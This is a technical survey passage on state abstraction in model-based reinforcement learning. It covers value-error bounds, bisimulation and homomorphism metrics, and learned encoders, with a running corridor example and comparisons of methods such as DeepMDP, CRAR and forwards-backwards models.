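This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced to study exploration. The transition error is more dangerous than the reward error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the transition error's coefficient grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), while the reward error's grows only linearly. For episodes of a fixed length H, *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) derives a bound with a factor of H² for the same reason.

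The value bound also limits how much the agent loses by planning in the abstract model. The same recursion works for optimal values, because the maxima of two lists differ by no more than the largest difference between corresponding entries. The optimal real value is therefore above the optimal abstract value by at most the bound. The lifted policy's real value is below the optimal abstract value by at most the same amount, so its total loss is at most twice the bound.

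*Approximate Homomorphisms* (Ravindran and Barto, 2004) proves this result for abstractions that also relabel actions. It builds the abstract model by averaging over the state-action pairs in each group, and its bound uses the range of the abstract rewards in place of R_max. *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Cevher, 2020) gives the same loss bound with errors measured between pairs of merged states. This version is easier to check because it does not require building the abstract model first.

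### How pessimistic the bound is

Suppose the floor is more slippery when the lamp is off, so that moves succeed with probability 0.91 when the lamp is on and 0.89 when it is off. A five-state model that uses 0.90 in both cases is off by 0.01 in the probability of moving and by 0.01 in the probability of staying, so e_P = 0.02. The rewards are exact, so e_R = 0.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Value bound | Tightest possible bound | Actual error in the corridor |
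|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | under 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | under 0.03 |

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost uninformative. The corresponding limit on the policy's loss is 198, which exceeds the largest possible loss. The lifted policy actually loses nothing, because going to the nearer end is still optimal.

Part of the problem is the derivation. It allows the model to misplace another e_P/2 of probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − e_P/2)ᵗ, which never falls below zero. This gives the bound

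1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_R) / (1 − γ(1 − e_P/2))

for R_max = 1, and the fourth column of the table comes from it. Their result compares two MDPs with the same states, but it also covers compression. One can spread each abstract transition probability over the states of its group, in the proportions that the real environment has. The result is a full-sized MDP that compresses exactly to the abstract one and has the same transition error.

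No better bound is possible using only e_R and e_P. Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state environment in which the agent always stays in the state where it starts. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives nothing. The model wrongly predicts that the agent moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.01 per step. With γ = 0.99, this error lowers the predicted value of the good state from 100 to about 50.

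In the corridor, by contrast, the misplaced probability goes to a neighbouring cell, where the agent is one step behind and can catch up. The bound does not distinguish the two cases, because e_P measures how much probability is misplaced but not where it goes.

Merging cells 0 and 1 on the original, non-slippery floor is a more extreme example. The averaged model has e_P = 1, so the value bound at γ = 0.9 is 45, even though the highest possible value is 10. The largest actual error is 0.82. The policy is still optimal because, as Ravindran and Barto point out, an optimal policy depends only on the order of the Q-values.

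Requiring only that each individual probability be nearly right can fail badly, as Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) show in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, one state leads with equal probability to n intermediate states, all of which lead to a permanent prize. Another state leads, also with equal probability, to n different intermediate states, which lead to nothing. No single probability differs by more than 1/n, so for large n an algorithm that tolerates small differences merges the two states, even though their L1 distance is 2, the largest possible. Abel and colleagues limit the difference for each group separately, and their loss bound contains the number of states because many small differences can add up.

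### A distance between states

Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether two states are equivalent with a distance that also takes into account where the probability goes. Their bisimulation metric satisfies

d(s, u) = maxₐ [ c_R |R(s, a) − R(u, a)| + c_T K_d(T(· | s, a), T(· | u, a)) ],

where c_R and c_T are positive weights that add up to at most 1. K_d is the Kantorovich distance, which is the lowest cost of turning one probability distribution into another by moving probability between states. Moving one unit from state x to state y costs d(x, y), so it is cheap to move probability between similar states.

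The definition is recursive, since d appears on both sides. To compute d, one starts with a distance of zero between all states and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After one pass, only states with different rewards have a nonzero distance between them. After two, states that lead to different rewards do too, and so on. The distances converge because each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most c_T.

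Two states end up at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar. A small change in the probabilities changes the distances only slightly, so noisy estimates no longer destroy the grouping. If c_T is at least γ, the metric also limits differences in optimal value:

c_R |V*(s) − V*(u)| ≤ d(s, u).

One can build an abstract model by picking a few seed states and grouping each with the states within a distance ε of it. Ferns and colleagues prove that a state's optimal value then differs from that of its group by at most 2ε/(c_R(1 − γ)).

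They tested this on a five-by-five grid and compared the metric with a faster one that treats any two states that are not bisimilar as equally far apart when moving probability between them. At high discount factors, the faster metric jumped from merging no states to merging all of them as ε grew. The Kantorovich metric gave a more gradual range of model sizes but took 100 to 10,000 times longer to compute. Its running time grows faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so it is impractical for the corridor with twenty lamps.

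### Comparing states whose actions have different names

The bisimulation metric compares the same action in both states, so it inherits the difficulty with mirror images. Taylor and colleagues fix this by first defining a distance between state-action pairs:

δ((s, a), (u, b)) = c_R |R(s, a) − R(u, b)| + c_T K_d(T(· | s, a), T(· | u, b)).

Each action in s has a closest action in u, and each action in u has a closest action in s. The distance between the two states is the largest distance between any action and its closest match, known as the Hausdorff distance. Two states are close if every action in either state has a good match in the other, even if the matching actions have different names.

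Taylor and colleagues prove that two states have distance zero under this metric exactly when some MDP homomorphism merges them. The metric never exceeds the bisimulation metric, and it still limits differences in optimal value. The following table shows both metrics for the original corridor, with c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9. We divide each distance by c_R to give an upper limit on the difference in value.

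| Cells | Limit from bisimulation metric | Limit with relabelled actions | Actual difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 and 1 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 and 1 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

The bisimulation metric puts cells −2 and 1 as far apart as possible. If two agents start there and alternate between right and left, exactly one is at an end at every step, so their rewards always differ. With relabelling, left in cell −2 matches right in cell 1, because both actions leave the agent at an end. The limits are still several times the actual differences in value, because the metric takes every action into account, including ones no sensible agent would take.

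### Choosing how small to make the model

The splitting algorithm finds the smallest exact model in a reasonable time, but Even-Dar and Mansour prove that finding the smallest model within a given error ε is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. The approximate problem is harder because near-equality is not transitive. State A can be close to B and B close to C, while A and C are too far apart to merge. B then has to be grouped with one or the other, and each such choice affects the rest.

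Their proof turns a clustering problem known to be hard into an MDP. Given points in m-dimensional space, the MDP has one state for each point and m actions, and the reward for action j is the point's j-th coordinate. Every action leads to a uniformly random state, so the states differ only in their rewards. Grouping the states within the allowed error is then the same as covering the points with a given number of small clusters.

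Even-Dar and Mansour also give a fast approximate algorithm, but its guarantee is weak. It returns either the original MDP, which is at most 2√|S| times larger than necessary, or a model that is as small as the best one but has up to √|S| times the allowed error. For the corridor with twenty lamps, √|S| is about 2,300.

In practice, one can compare a few candidate models instead. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) compares a coarse grouping with a finer one that splits its groups. The method computes Q-values in the coarse model, then updates them once using the finer model estimated from data. If the largest change is more than noise could explain, the method selects the finer grouping. For example, if the coarse model merges cells 0 and 1 and the finer one keeps all five cells separate, the update changes a Q-value by up to 0.82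 at γ = 0.9. By the paper's formula, with a 5% chance of error, this change exceeds the noise threshold after about 2,100 recorded steps for each state-action pair. With less data, the agent keeps the coarse model.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, makes the choice continuous. Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that studies how much a message can shrink if some error is acceptable. In this version the encoder can assign a state to several abstract states with different probabilities, and does the same for actions. The method minimises

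I_S + λ I_A + β · (average distortion),

where I_S and I_A measure how much information the abstraction retains about states and actions. The distortion is the difference in reward plus γ times a Kantorovich distance between next states. A small β gives a coarse model and a large β a detailed one.

Rosas also proves that the error in the agent's values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of the learning error and the abstraction error. The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the abstract problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the abstraction distorts the real one. Once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error, further planning in the same model helps little, so the method increases β and continues in a finer model.

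The experiments included three standard small tasks: moving between four rooms, driving a taxi passenger to a destination, and fetching a key to open a door. The table shows each abstraction's size as a share of the original number of state-action pairs. For the rate-distortion method, this is an effective size calculated from the retained information.

| Task | State-action pairs | Bisimulation | Homomorphism | Rate-distortion |
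|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Bisimulation does not compress any of these tasks. The rate-distortion models are smaller than the homomorphisms because they only have to produce an optimal policy, not correct values. In Taxi, most of the reduction comes from actions, since picking up and dropping off a passenger matter in only a few places. The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the last column describes the first model whose policy was optimal, and an agent would not know when it had reached that point. All the tasks were also small enough to list every state.

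### Distances for neural networks

Neural-network methods cannot compare all actions in all pairs of states, so many of them use a simpler metric that depends on one policy π. It replaces the maximum over actions with an average over the actions that π chooses. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this average can hide important differences between states. In its example, the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in each of two states. Action a₀ earns nothing in either state, while a₁ earns a reward of 1 in the first and a₂ earns 1 in the second. The average reward is one half in both states, and the metric gives them a distance of zero, although the agent needs a different action in each.

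Their revision compares the rewards of individual actions before averaging. It draws one action for each state and takes the expected absolute difference in reward, which is one half in the example. But comparing the first state with itself, using two independently drawn actions, also gives one half. The revised measure is therefore not a true distance, and a positive value does not by itself show that two states differ. The method also learns a separate comparison of state-action pairs, which is more informative.

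The revision also learns how much weight to give immediate rewards and next states during training, whereas earlier methods fix these weights in advance. The authors prove that the calculation still converges if the weights settle or change only slightly from step to step, and they report better results on simulated robot tasks.

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, take a more direct route from the value bound to a learned encoder. They train the encoder and the abstract model together to minimise two losses, one for predicting the reward and one for predicting the distribution of the next abstract state. If ℓ_R and ℓ_P are the largest values of these losses over all states and actions, the value error is at most

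(ℓ_R + γKℓ_P) / (1 − γ).

The derivation has the same three steps as before, but ℓ_P now weights the misplaced probability by how far it has to move in the abstract space, and K is the largest change in abstract value per unit of distance. For the corridor whose slipperiness depends on the lamp, we can place the five cells one unit apart on a line. The model misplaces 0.01 of probability by one unit, so ℓ_P = 0.01. Neighbouring values differ by at most 1.1, so K is at most 1.1. The bound is then about 0.1, compared with 0.9 from the L1 distance. The actual error is under 0.02.

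This improvement depends on smoothness. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its outputs are never more than L times as far apart as its inputs. If the abstract rewards have constant K_R and the abstract transitions have constant L, then K is at most K_R/(1 − γL), provided that γL is less than 1. Otherwise there may be no finite K, and in that case the guarantee is lost. Shrinking the abstract space doesn't improve the guarantee, because halving all distances halves ℓ_P but doubles K.

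Under these assumptions, two states that the encoder places close together must have similar values, up to the model's error. Gelada and colleagues found that the method recovered the hidden structure of a synthetic environment, and that adding its losses to a model-free agent greatly improved performance on Atari games. The guarantee above requires small losses everywhere, but training measures them only on recorded data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the simulation lemma for average error on such data, with an extra term for how much the agent's policy differs from the policy that collected the data.

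### Errors that grow during a rollout

In a rollout, the model predicts many steps ahead by using each prediction as the input for the next. Its errors then accumulate. Suppose the model is wrong by at most ε on a single step from a correct input, and that its transition function has Lipschitz constant L. If a prediction is already off by E, the next step turns this into at most LE and adds a new error of at most ε. After n steps the error is at most

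ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a bound of this kind for models with random transitions, using the Kantorovich distance. The table shows how strongly the bound depends on L when the one-step error is 0.01.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
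| 30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

With L = 1.1, an error of one hundredth of a cell at each step can accumulate to more than one and a half cells after 30 steps. With L = 0.9, the total never exceeds 0.1 cells, however long the rollout. Real environments can mix both kinds of behaviour. The corridor's walls, for example, remove errors. If the model places the agent in cell 1 when it is really in cell 0, two steps to the right put both the prediction and the agent in cell 2.

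This also explains the condition γL < 1 in the guarantee for learned encoders. An early error can grow by a factor of L at each step, while discounting multiplies its effect on the return by γ. If γL is less than 1, the discounted error shrinks at each step and its total effect stays finite. With γ = 0.9, L = 1.1 just meets the condition, since γL = 0.99.

Planning can make model errors more harmful, because the agent searches for the actions with the highest predicted return, and some of those predictions are high only because the model is wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem "model exploitation". Common remedies are to keep rollouts short, or to train several models and distrust predictions on which they disagree. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) instead uses a model that directly predicts the result of a whole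 sequence of actions, so it does not use its own predictions as inputs.

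## Learning the encoder and the transition model from recorded transitions

The splitting algorithm needs a complete list of transition probabilities, and the error bounds apply to an encoder already chosen. An agent that sees its environment only as pictures has neither a list of these probabilities nor an encoder, so it must learn the encoder and the abstract transition model together from records of what happened when it acted. The method of van der Pol and colleagues does this in separate steps, and a theorem gives the conditions under which the result is an exact homomorphism.

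### Recording and training

The agent first records 1,000 trajectories while acting at random. Each step gives a record (s, a, r, s′) of the state, the action, the reward and the next state.

Three neural networks then learn from these records. The first is the encoder φ. The second, A, takes an abstract state z and an action a and outputs a displacement, so that the abstract transition model is

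F(z, a) = z + A(z, a).

The third, R̄, predicts the reward from the abstract state alone, which is enough when the reward depends only on the state, as it does in the corridor.

Suppose the encoder ignores the lamp and places the corridor's five cells at equal distances along a line. Then A must output one spacing for right and minus one spacing for left, except at the walls, where it must output zero for right in cell 2 and left in cell −2. The displacement corresponds to the abstract action, and A corresponds to the action map g_s, which can map the same real action to different abstract actions in different states.

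For N records, write zₙ = φ(sₙ) for the encoded state and ẑₙ = zₙ + A(zₙ, aₙ) for the predicted next one. Training minimises the loss

L = (1/N) Σ [ d(φ(s′ₙ), ẑₙ) + d(R(sₙ), R̄(zₙ)) + Σ d₋(φ(u), ẑₙ) ],

where the inner sum runs over a few states u picked at random from the same trajectory, and

d(x, y) = ½‖x − y‖²

d₋(x, y) = max(0, ε − d(x, y)), with ε = 1.

The first two terms measure how far the model is from satisfying the commuting condition and the reward equation, respectively. The third penalises predictions that land close to some other state, because otherwise the encoder could map every state to the same point. This penalty stops once d reaches 1, which corresponds to a gap of √2.

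### From vectors to a transition table

Value iteration runs over the encodings of 1,024 recorded states, as the first section described. The transition model's prediction rarely coincides exactly with one of these points, so van der Pol and colleagues turn it into probabilities with a softmax. The probability of moving from point xᵢ to point xⱼ under action a is

exp(−d(xⱼ, xᵢ + A(xᵢ, a)) / τ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all points.

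Points close to the prediction get most of the probability, and the temperature τ controls how sharply it falls off with distance.

For the corridor without the lamp, we place neighbouring cells 1.41 apart, the smallest equal spacing at which no wrong cell incurs a penalty. If the model has learned the displacements correctly, going right from cell 0 gives the following row of the table.

| Next cell | Distance d from the prediction | Probability at τ = 0.1 | Probability at τ = 1 |
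|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 | under 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| −1 | 4 | under 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | under 0.0001 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1 | under 0.0001 | 0.21 |

At τ = 0.1 the table is almost deterministic, and value iteration gives values within 0.001 of the true ones. At τ = 1 the model wrongly predicts that an agent in an end cell will often slip out of it. The values fall from 10 to about 7.4 in the end cells, from 9 to about 6.4 in their neighbours, and from 8.1 to about 5.9 in the centre, but the best actions stay the same.

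A larger table needs a lower temperature, because the small probabilities of many wrong points add up. If all 1,023 wrong points were at distance 1 from the prediction, the correct point would get a probability of 0.96 at τ = 0.1 and only 0.003 at τ = 1. Van der Pol and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻²⁰ and kept the one that worked best on the training goals.

They then run 500 sweeps of value iteration, which gives a Q-value for every sampled point and every action. To act, the agent encodes its current state and averages the Q-values of the sampled points, weighted by a second softmax over distance. Its temperature is 10⁻²⁰, so in practice the agent uses the Q-values of the nearest point and takes the action with the highest one. The lifting formula is unnecessary because the table lists the real actions, not the displacements.

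When the task was to fetch a key and carry it to a corner, the agent needed an average of 8.6 steps to reach its training goals, compared with 10 for the model-free agent. Van der Pol and colleagues plotted the abstract states and found two grids, one for the agent's positions before it picks up the key and one for those afterwards. The results got worse only when planning used 256 or fewer sampled states.

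The table has about a million entries per action and only covers places near recorded states. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) follows a newer approach that avoids the table. The encoder and the transition model again learn together from recordings without rewards, by predicting the next abstract state, but the agent then plans by searching directly for a good sequence of actions in the abstract space.

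### When the result is an exact homomorphism

Van der Pol and colleagues prove that the learned model approaches an MDP homomorphism if the following conditions hold:

- The MDP is deterministic.
- The records contain every state-action pair, and the sampled points include every abstract state.
- The loss converges to zero.
- The temperature τ is much smaller than 1 and than ε.

The proof relies on every term of the loss being nonnegative, so if the total goes to zero, every term does. The first term then puts the prediction at the correct next abstract state, whose softmax weight is e⁰ = 1. The third keeps every other state at least ε away from the prediction, so each has a weight of at most e^(−ε/τ), which is close to zero when τ is small. The table therefore gives the correct next state a probability close to 1, as the commuting condition requires. The second term makes the predicted rewards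 correct.

In practice, the loss does not reach zero. Van der Pol and colleagues point out that they pick the comparison states u uniformly, so u is sometimes the correct next state. The first term then pulls the prediction towards the same point that the third term pushes it away from. In the corridor, a random agent spends equal time in all five cells, so about one comparison state in five is the correct next cell. When the prediction is perfect, each such case adds 1 to the loss, so with one comparison state per record, the average loss cannot fall below 0.2, even for a perfect model. Removing the correct next state from the comparisons would fix this.

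A homomorphism may merge states, but the third term of the loss penalises merging. If the encoder folded the corridor and mapped cells −1 and 1 to the same point, the prediction for "left from cell 0" would coincide with the encoding of cell 1, and the loss would rise whenever u was cell 1. The same term also penalises leaving the lamp out of the encoding. A loss of zero, with every state among the comparisons, requires a separate abstract state for every state the agent can reach, so the method reduces the number of dimensions but not the number of states.

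Van der Pol and colleagues saw a related limit in a task where the agent shifts a picture of a garment to a target position. The encoder arranged each garment's 49 positions in a square grid, but the grids for different garments did not line up, even though the actions have the same effect on every garment. Since each trajectory contains only one garment, the loss neither pushes the representations of different garments apart nor pulls them together. The researchers leave merging equivalent states to future work and note that their early attempts to learn discrete abstract states during training were unstable.

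### A map of a maze in two numbers

Simple environments need far fewer than fifty dimensions. *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations* (François-Lavet, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent called CRAR that uses only two or three. CRAR also predicts the next abstract state by adding a displacement to the current one. The main difference is that it trains a Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, on the same abstract states, so the encoder has to support model-free learning as well as prediction.

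Training minimises the sum of five losses, where z and z′ are the encodings of a state and its recorded successor:

- The transition loss is ‖z + A(z, a) − z′‖².
- The reward loss is the squared error in predicting r.
- The discount loss is the squared error in predicting the discount factor. The true factor is zero when an episode ends, so this teaches the model where episodes end.
- The Q-loss is (Q(z, a) − Y)², where the target Y is the recorded reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action.
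- The representation loss contains exp(−5‖z₁ − z₂‖) for pairs of recorded states, which spreads the abstract states out. A further penalty applies when a coordinate leaves the range from −1 to 1.

François-Lavet and colleagues tested the encoder in a small maze that the agent sees as a 48-by-48-pixel picture. The maze has no rewards, so only the transition loss and the representation loss matter. From 5,000 random steps, the encoder learned to represent each picture by two numbers. Plotting these numbers gives a recognisable map of the maze, with its left part, its right part and the junction between them. The standard visualisation method t-SNE, which compares only how similar the pictures look and ignores which ones follow each other, produced no meaningful map from the same kind of pictures.

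An optional sixth loss makes the map easier to read by rewarding displacements that point in a chosen direction. A designer can specify, for example, that a certain action should increase the first coordinate. In a second environment, where a paddle catches falling blocks, three numbers were enough to represent the paddle's position and the block's two coordinates.

To choose an action, CRAR simulates the most promising actions a few steps ahead and uses the Q-network to estimate the value of what comes after. It does this without building a transition table. It then adds up the estimates from all search depths, from zero to the maximum. The deepest estimate relies most on the transition model, so including the shallower ones limits the effect of model errors. On randomly generated mazes, with 200,000 random steps as training data, this combination scored higher than the Q-network or the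 model alone. With 500,000 steps, planning was no longer crucial.

### Learning which state-action pairs belong together

*Online Abstraction with MDP Homomorphisms for Deep Learning* (Biza and Platt, 2019) adapts the splitting algorithm for state-action pairs, which found the corridor's fold, to work on recorded transitions. Unlike the previous two methods, it reduces the number of states, producing a small, finite MDP that value iteration can solve exactly.

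As before, the algorithm first groups the recorded state-action pairs by reward and then splits groups whose members lead to different groups of states. But a state's group depends on all its actions, and each record contains the result of only one. In an environment with continuous states, the agent may never return to the same state to try the others. Biza and Platt therefore train a classifier to predict the group of any state-action pair. They put two states in the same group if the classifier predicts the same set of groups for their actions. After each round of splits, they retrain the classifier on the new groups, and they stop when no group needs splitting.

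They tested this on simulated tasks in which an agent picks up pucks and puts them down. The agent sees the scene from above as a 112-by-112-pixel image, and each pixel is a possible action, for a total of 12,544. Almost all of these actions are equivalent to many others, since it rarely matters exactly where the agent puts a puck. For stacking two pucks, the smallest model has three states: both pucks on the ground, one in the hand, and one on top of the other.

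Biza and Platt prove that the algorithm finds a correct grouping as the number of independently sampled transitions goes to infinity. The proof assumes deterministic transitions, a finite number of actions, a positive chance of visiting every state-action pair, and a classifier that copies the group of the nearest recorded pair. With real data and a neural network, the learned model was nearly optimal for stacking three pucks but worse for building stairs or arranging pucks so that they touch.

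The classifier is the weak point, because one wrong prediction among the 12,544 actions can put a state into the wrong group. Even if it were right 99.99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would classify every action correctly for only about 29% of states. The errors also build up, because the classifier's predictions in one round determine its training labels for the next. Biza and Platt observed that the error rate grew exponentially with the number of rounds. Ignoring low-confidence predictions helped with stacking, but in the harder tasks the classifier was often wrong with high confidence.

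*STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns discrete abstract states without repeated splitting. Its encoder rounds each output coordinate to one of a few fixed levels, so every image gets a discrete code. The network learns to predict the next code and to identify the action that links two consecutive codes. The codes of the recorded images then form a graph with actions as its edges. Ideally, images that are interchangeable for planning get the same code, but the training does not require it.

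### Actions that lead to the same place

Going left from cell 1 and going right from cell −1 both lead to cell 0, and what happens afterwards is the same. An agent that has learned the value of one move should not have to learn the value of the other from scratch. Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2022) build an abstraction from this observation in *Using Forwards-Backwards Models to Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*.

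They train one model to predict the next state from a state and an action, and another to predict the previous state from a state and the action that led to it. The designer chooses one action as the reference, say right. To find the value of going left from cell 1, the agent uses the first model to predict that it will reach cell 0. It then uses the second to predict the cell from which going right leads to cell 0, which is cell −1. Finally, it looks up the Q-value of going right from cell −1.

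The method assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. The corridor as defined breaks the second condition, because its reward depends on the cell where a step begins. Left from cell 2 and right from cell 0 both lead to cell 1, but their Q-values are 9.1 and 8.1. If the corridor gave the reward for arriving at an end, or staying there, both Q-values would be 9. Another problem is that the agent can never reach cell −2 by going right, so moves that lead there have no equivalent and need their own Q-values.

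Mavor-Parker and colleagues prove that their mapping is an MDP homomorphism, but only after extending the definition to let the state map depend on the action. For example, cell 1 maps to cell −1 when the agent considers going left, and to itself when it considers going right. The abstract MDP they define has a single action, so an agent planning inside it would have no choices to make. In practice, the agent still compares all the real actions and uses the mapping only to look up their values. This works even without the theorem, because two moves with the same reward and the same next state must have the same Q-value.

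In a maze of 54 cells with a perfect model, the method reduced the number of Q-values from 216 to 67. In CartPole, it learned its models from three episodes and reached a score of 175 after about 12 in total, while an ordinary Q-network needed about 16 to converge. It also did better than van der Pol and colleagues' method when data were scarce.

The researchers then tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games with some randomness. After 250,000 frames, it scored almost four times as high as an ordinary Q-network, averaged over the games and two training algorithms. With the better algorithm at this stage, it scored more than three times as high as the Q-network in Asterix and Seaquest, where it merges the most actions, but about the same in the other three games. With more training, the ordinary Q-network caught up and reached higher peak scores in all five games,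 probably because the games violate the method's assumptions.

### Choosing the shape of the abstract space in advance

A designer may know that turning in place eventually brings an agent back to where it started, without knowing how many turns that takes. In *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space*, Delliaux, François-Lavet and colleagues (2025) build such knowledge into the abstract space. If an action moves the agent around a loop, one coordinate of the abstract state is an angle on a circle. The transition model still adds a displacement, but the angle wraps around after a full circle.

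Their first example is a corridor of seven cells whose ends are joined, so an agent leaving on the right comes back on the left. The model was not given the number of cells, but it learned to add 2π/7, one seventh of a full turn, to the angle for each step to the right. For a grid that wraps around in both directions, the abstract space is a torus, with one angle for the row and one for the column.

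Most environments are only partly symmetric. In the first-person game environment VizDoom, the abstract state has one angle for the agent's direction and two ordinary coordinates for its position. The designer also specifies which coordinates each action should not change, and the loss penalises any change to them. When the agent turned on the spot, its encoded position stayed at a single point while its angle went around the circle.

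Delliaux and colleagues trained the models on data from a random policy and tested them on held-out transitions. The table shows how often the correct next state was the closest match to the prediction.

| Model | Torus grid | VizDoom |
|---|---|---|
| With known geometry | 96% | 81% |
| Same number of dimensions, no known geometry | 56% | 59% |
| Van der Pol and colleagues' method | 12% | 42% |
| Earlier method with rotation matrices | 100% | 18% |

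The torus grid has only 50 transitions, so each run tested the model on only five. The VizDoom comparison is more informative, and it suggests that forcing everything into a symmetric form does harm when only part of the environment is symmetric. The method with rotation matrices, which imposes this form on everything, had the best result on the torus but the worst in VizDoom.

*Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2026) also imposes a fully symmetric form. It represents a state as a list of complex numbers of absolute value 1, and each action multiplies this list, entry by entry, by a fixed list of its own. This form cannot represent the corridor's walls without giving all five cells the same code. Right leads to cell 2 from both cell 1 and cell 2, so multiplying the codes of these two cells by the same numbers must give the same result, which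 is possible only if the codes are already equal. The same argument then applies to cells 0 and 1, and so on along the corridor. The scheme also cannot distinguish "turn, then walk" from "walk, then turn", because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Delliaux and colleagues avoid both problems because their displacement can depend on the current state.

Their method still needs a designer who knows the symmetry, and it assumes that the symmetry is exact and the environment deterministic.

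### Which designs find the fold

Of the five main designs, only Biza and Platt's would merge the mirror-image cells of the corridor, but it depends on the rewards. If the recordings contained no rewards, all state-action pairs would start in one group and stay there. The encoder of François-Lavet and colleagues, by contrast, learned its map of the maze from recordings without rewards.

| Method | What it needs besides recorded transitions | What it produces | Cells −1 and 1 |
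|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol and colleagues | A temperature, tuned on training goals | 50-number vectors and a transition table | Separate |
| François-Lavet and colleagues | Nothing further | Two or three numbers, a transition model and a Q-network | Separate |
| Biza and Platt | Informative rewards | A small finite MDP | Merged |
| Mavor-Parker and colleagues | A reference action | Shared Q-values for moves with the same result | Separate, but moves from them to cell 0 share a value |
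| Delliaux and colleagues | The shape of the space and the coordinates each action changes | Positions in that space and a transition model | Separate |

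## Training signals that keep the representation from collapsing

An encoder that maps every state to the same point c satisfies the commuting condition perfectly. If the abstract transition model also returns c whatever the action, then

φ(T(s, a)) = c = F(c, a) = F(φ(s), a)

for every state and action. Researchers call this failure collapse. The collapsed model never makes a prediction error, but an agent cannot plan with it because all actions have the same predicted outcome.

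Training can also drift towards collapse from a good starting point. If a model's predictions are slightly wrong, halving all encodings also halves the errors, which cuts the squared prediction loss to a quarter even though the model has learned nothing. Another training signal has to prevent this, and the choice of signal largely determines what information the encoder keeps.

### What collapse costs in the corridor

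Van der Pol and colleagues prevent collapse with a contrastive loss, which penalises predictions that land near randomly chosen comparison states, called negatives. The table compares the constant encoder with one that ignores the lamp and places the five cells 1.41 apart on a line. Its values are for an agent that spends equal time in every cell.

| Part of the loss | Constant encoder | Cells 1.41 apart |
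|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next abstract state | 0 | 0 |
| Predicting the reward | 0.12 | 0 |
| Each negative from a wrong cell | 1 | 0 |
| Each negative from the correct next cell | 1 | 1 |

The constant encoder has zero prediction loss. Its reward loss is 0.12, which is half the average squared error of 0.24 from always guessing 0.4, its best guess. Each negative adds a much larger loss of 1. Spacing the cells 1.41 apart removes this loss for wrong cells.

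Without negative samples, only the reward term penalizes collapse, and this penalty shrinks as rewards become rarer. If one state in a hundred gave a reward, the constant encoder's loss would be only about 0.005.

Van der Pol and colleagues measured the effect in the room with the key. The table shows the average number of steps the agent needed to reach its training goals. Episodes ended after 100 steps, so an average above 80 means the agent usually failed.

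| Negatives per record | With reward loss | Without reward loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 74.3 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 8.5 |

A single negative prevented collapse only when combined with the reward loss. With three negatives, the reward loss made no difference. The reward loss alone did not prevent collapse, probably because rewards in this task are sparse. The representation also collapsed without negatives in the task of shifting pictures of garments. The encoder mapped the pictures to just a few points, and the agent needed about 63 steps instead of 5.

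### Reconstructing the observation

An older remedy is to train a second network, the decoder, to reproduce the observation from the abstract state. A constant encoder then does badly, because the decoder can only output the average observation.

Reconstruction forces the encoder to keep whatever changes many pixels, whether or not it matters for acting. The encoder will keep the corridor's lamp if it is visible, and may even drop the agent to do so. Suppose the lamp lights up 200 pixels, the agent is a marker of 10 pixels, and the encoder can output only two different codes. Using the codes for the lamp reduces the squared error by 200 × 0.25 = 50. Using them for the agent's position reduces it by less than 8, the total error that the agent's movement causes. The encoder with the lowest error therefore records the lamp and ignores the agent. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable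 RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, likewise argue that an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together) does better by memorising irrelevant noise than by keeping useful information that varies less.

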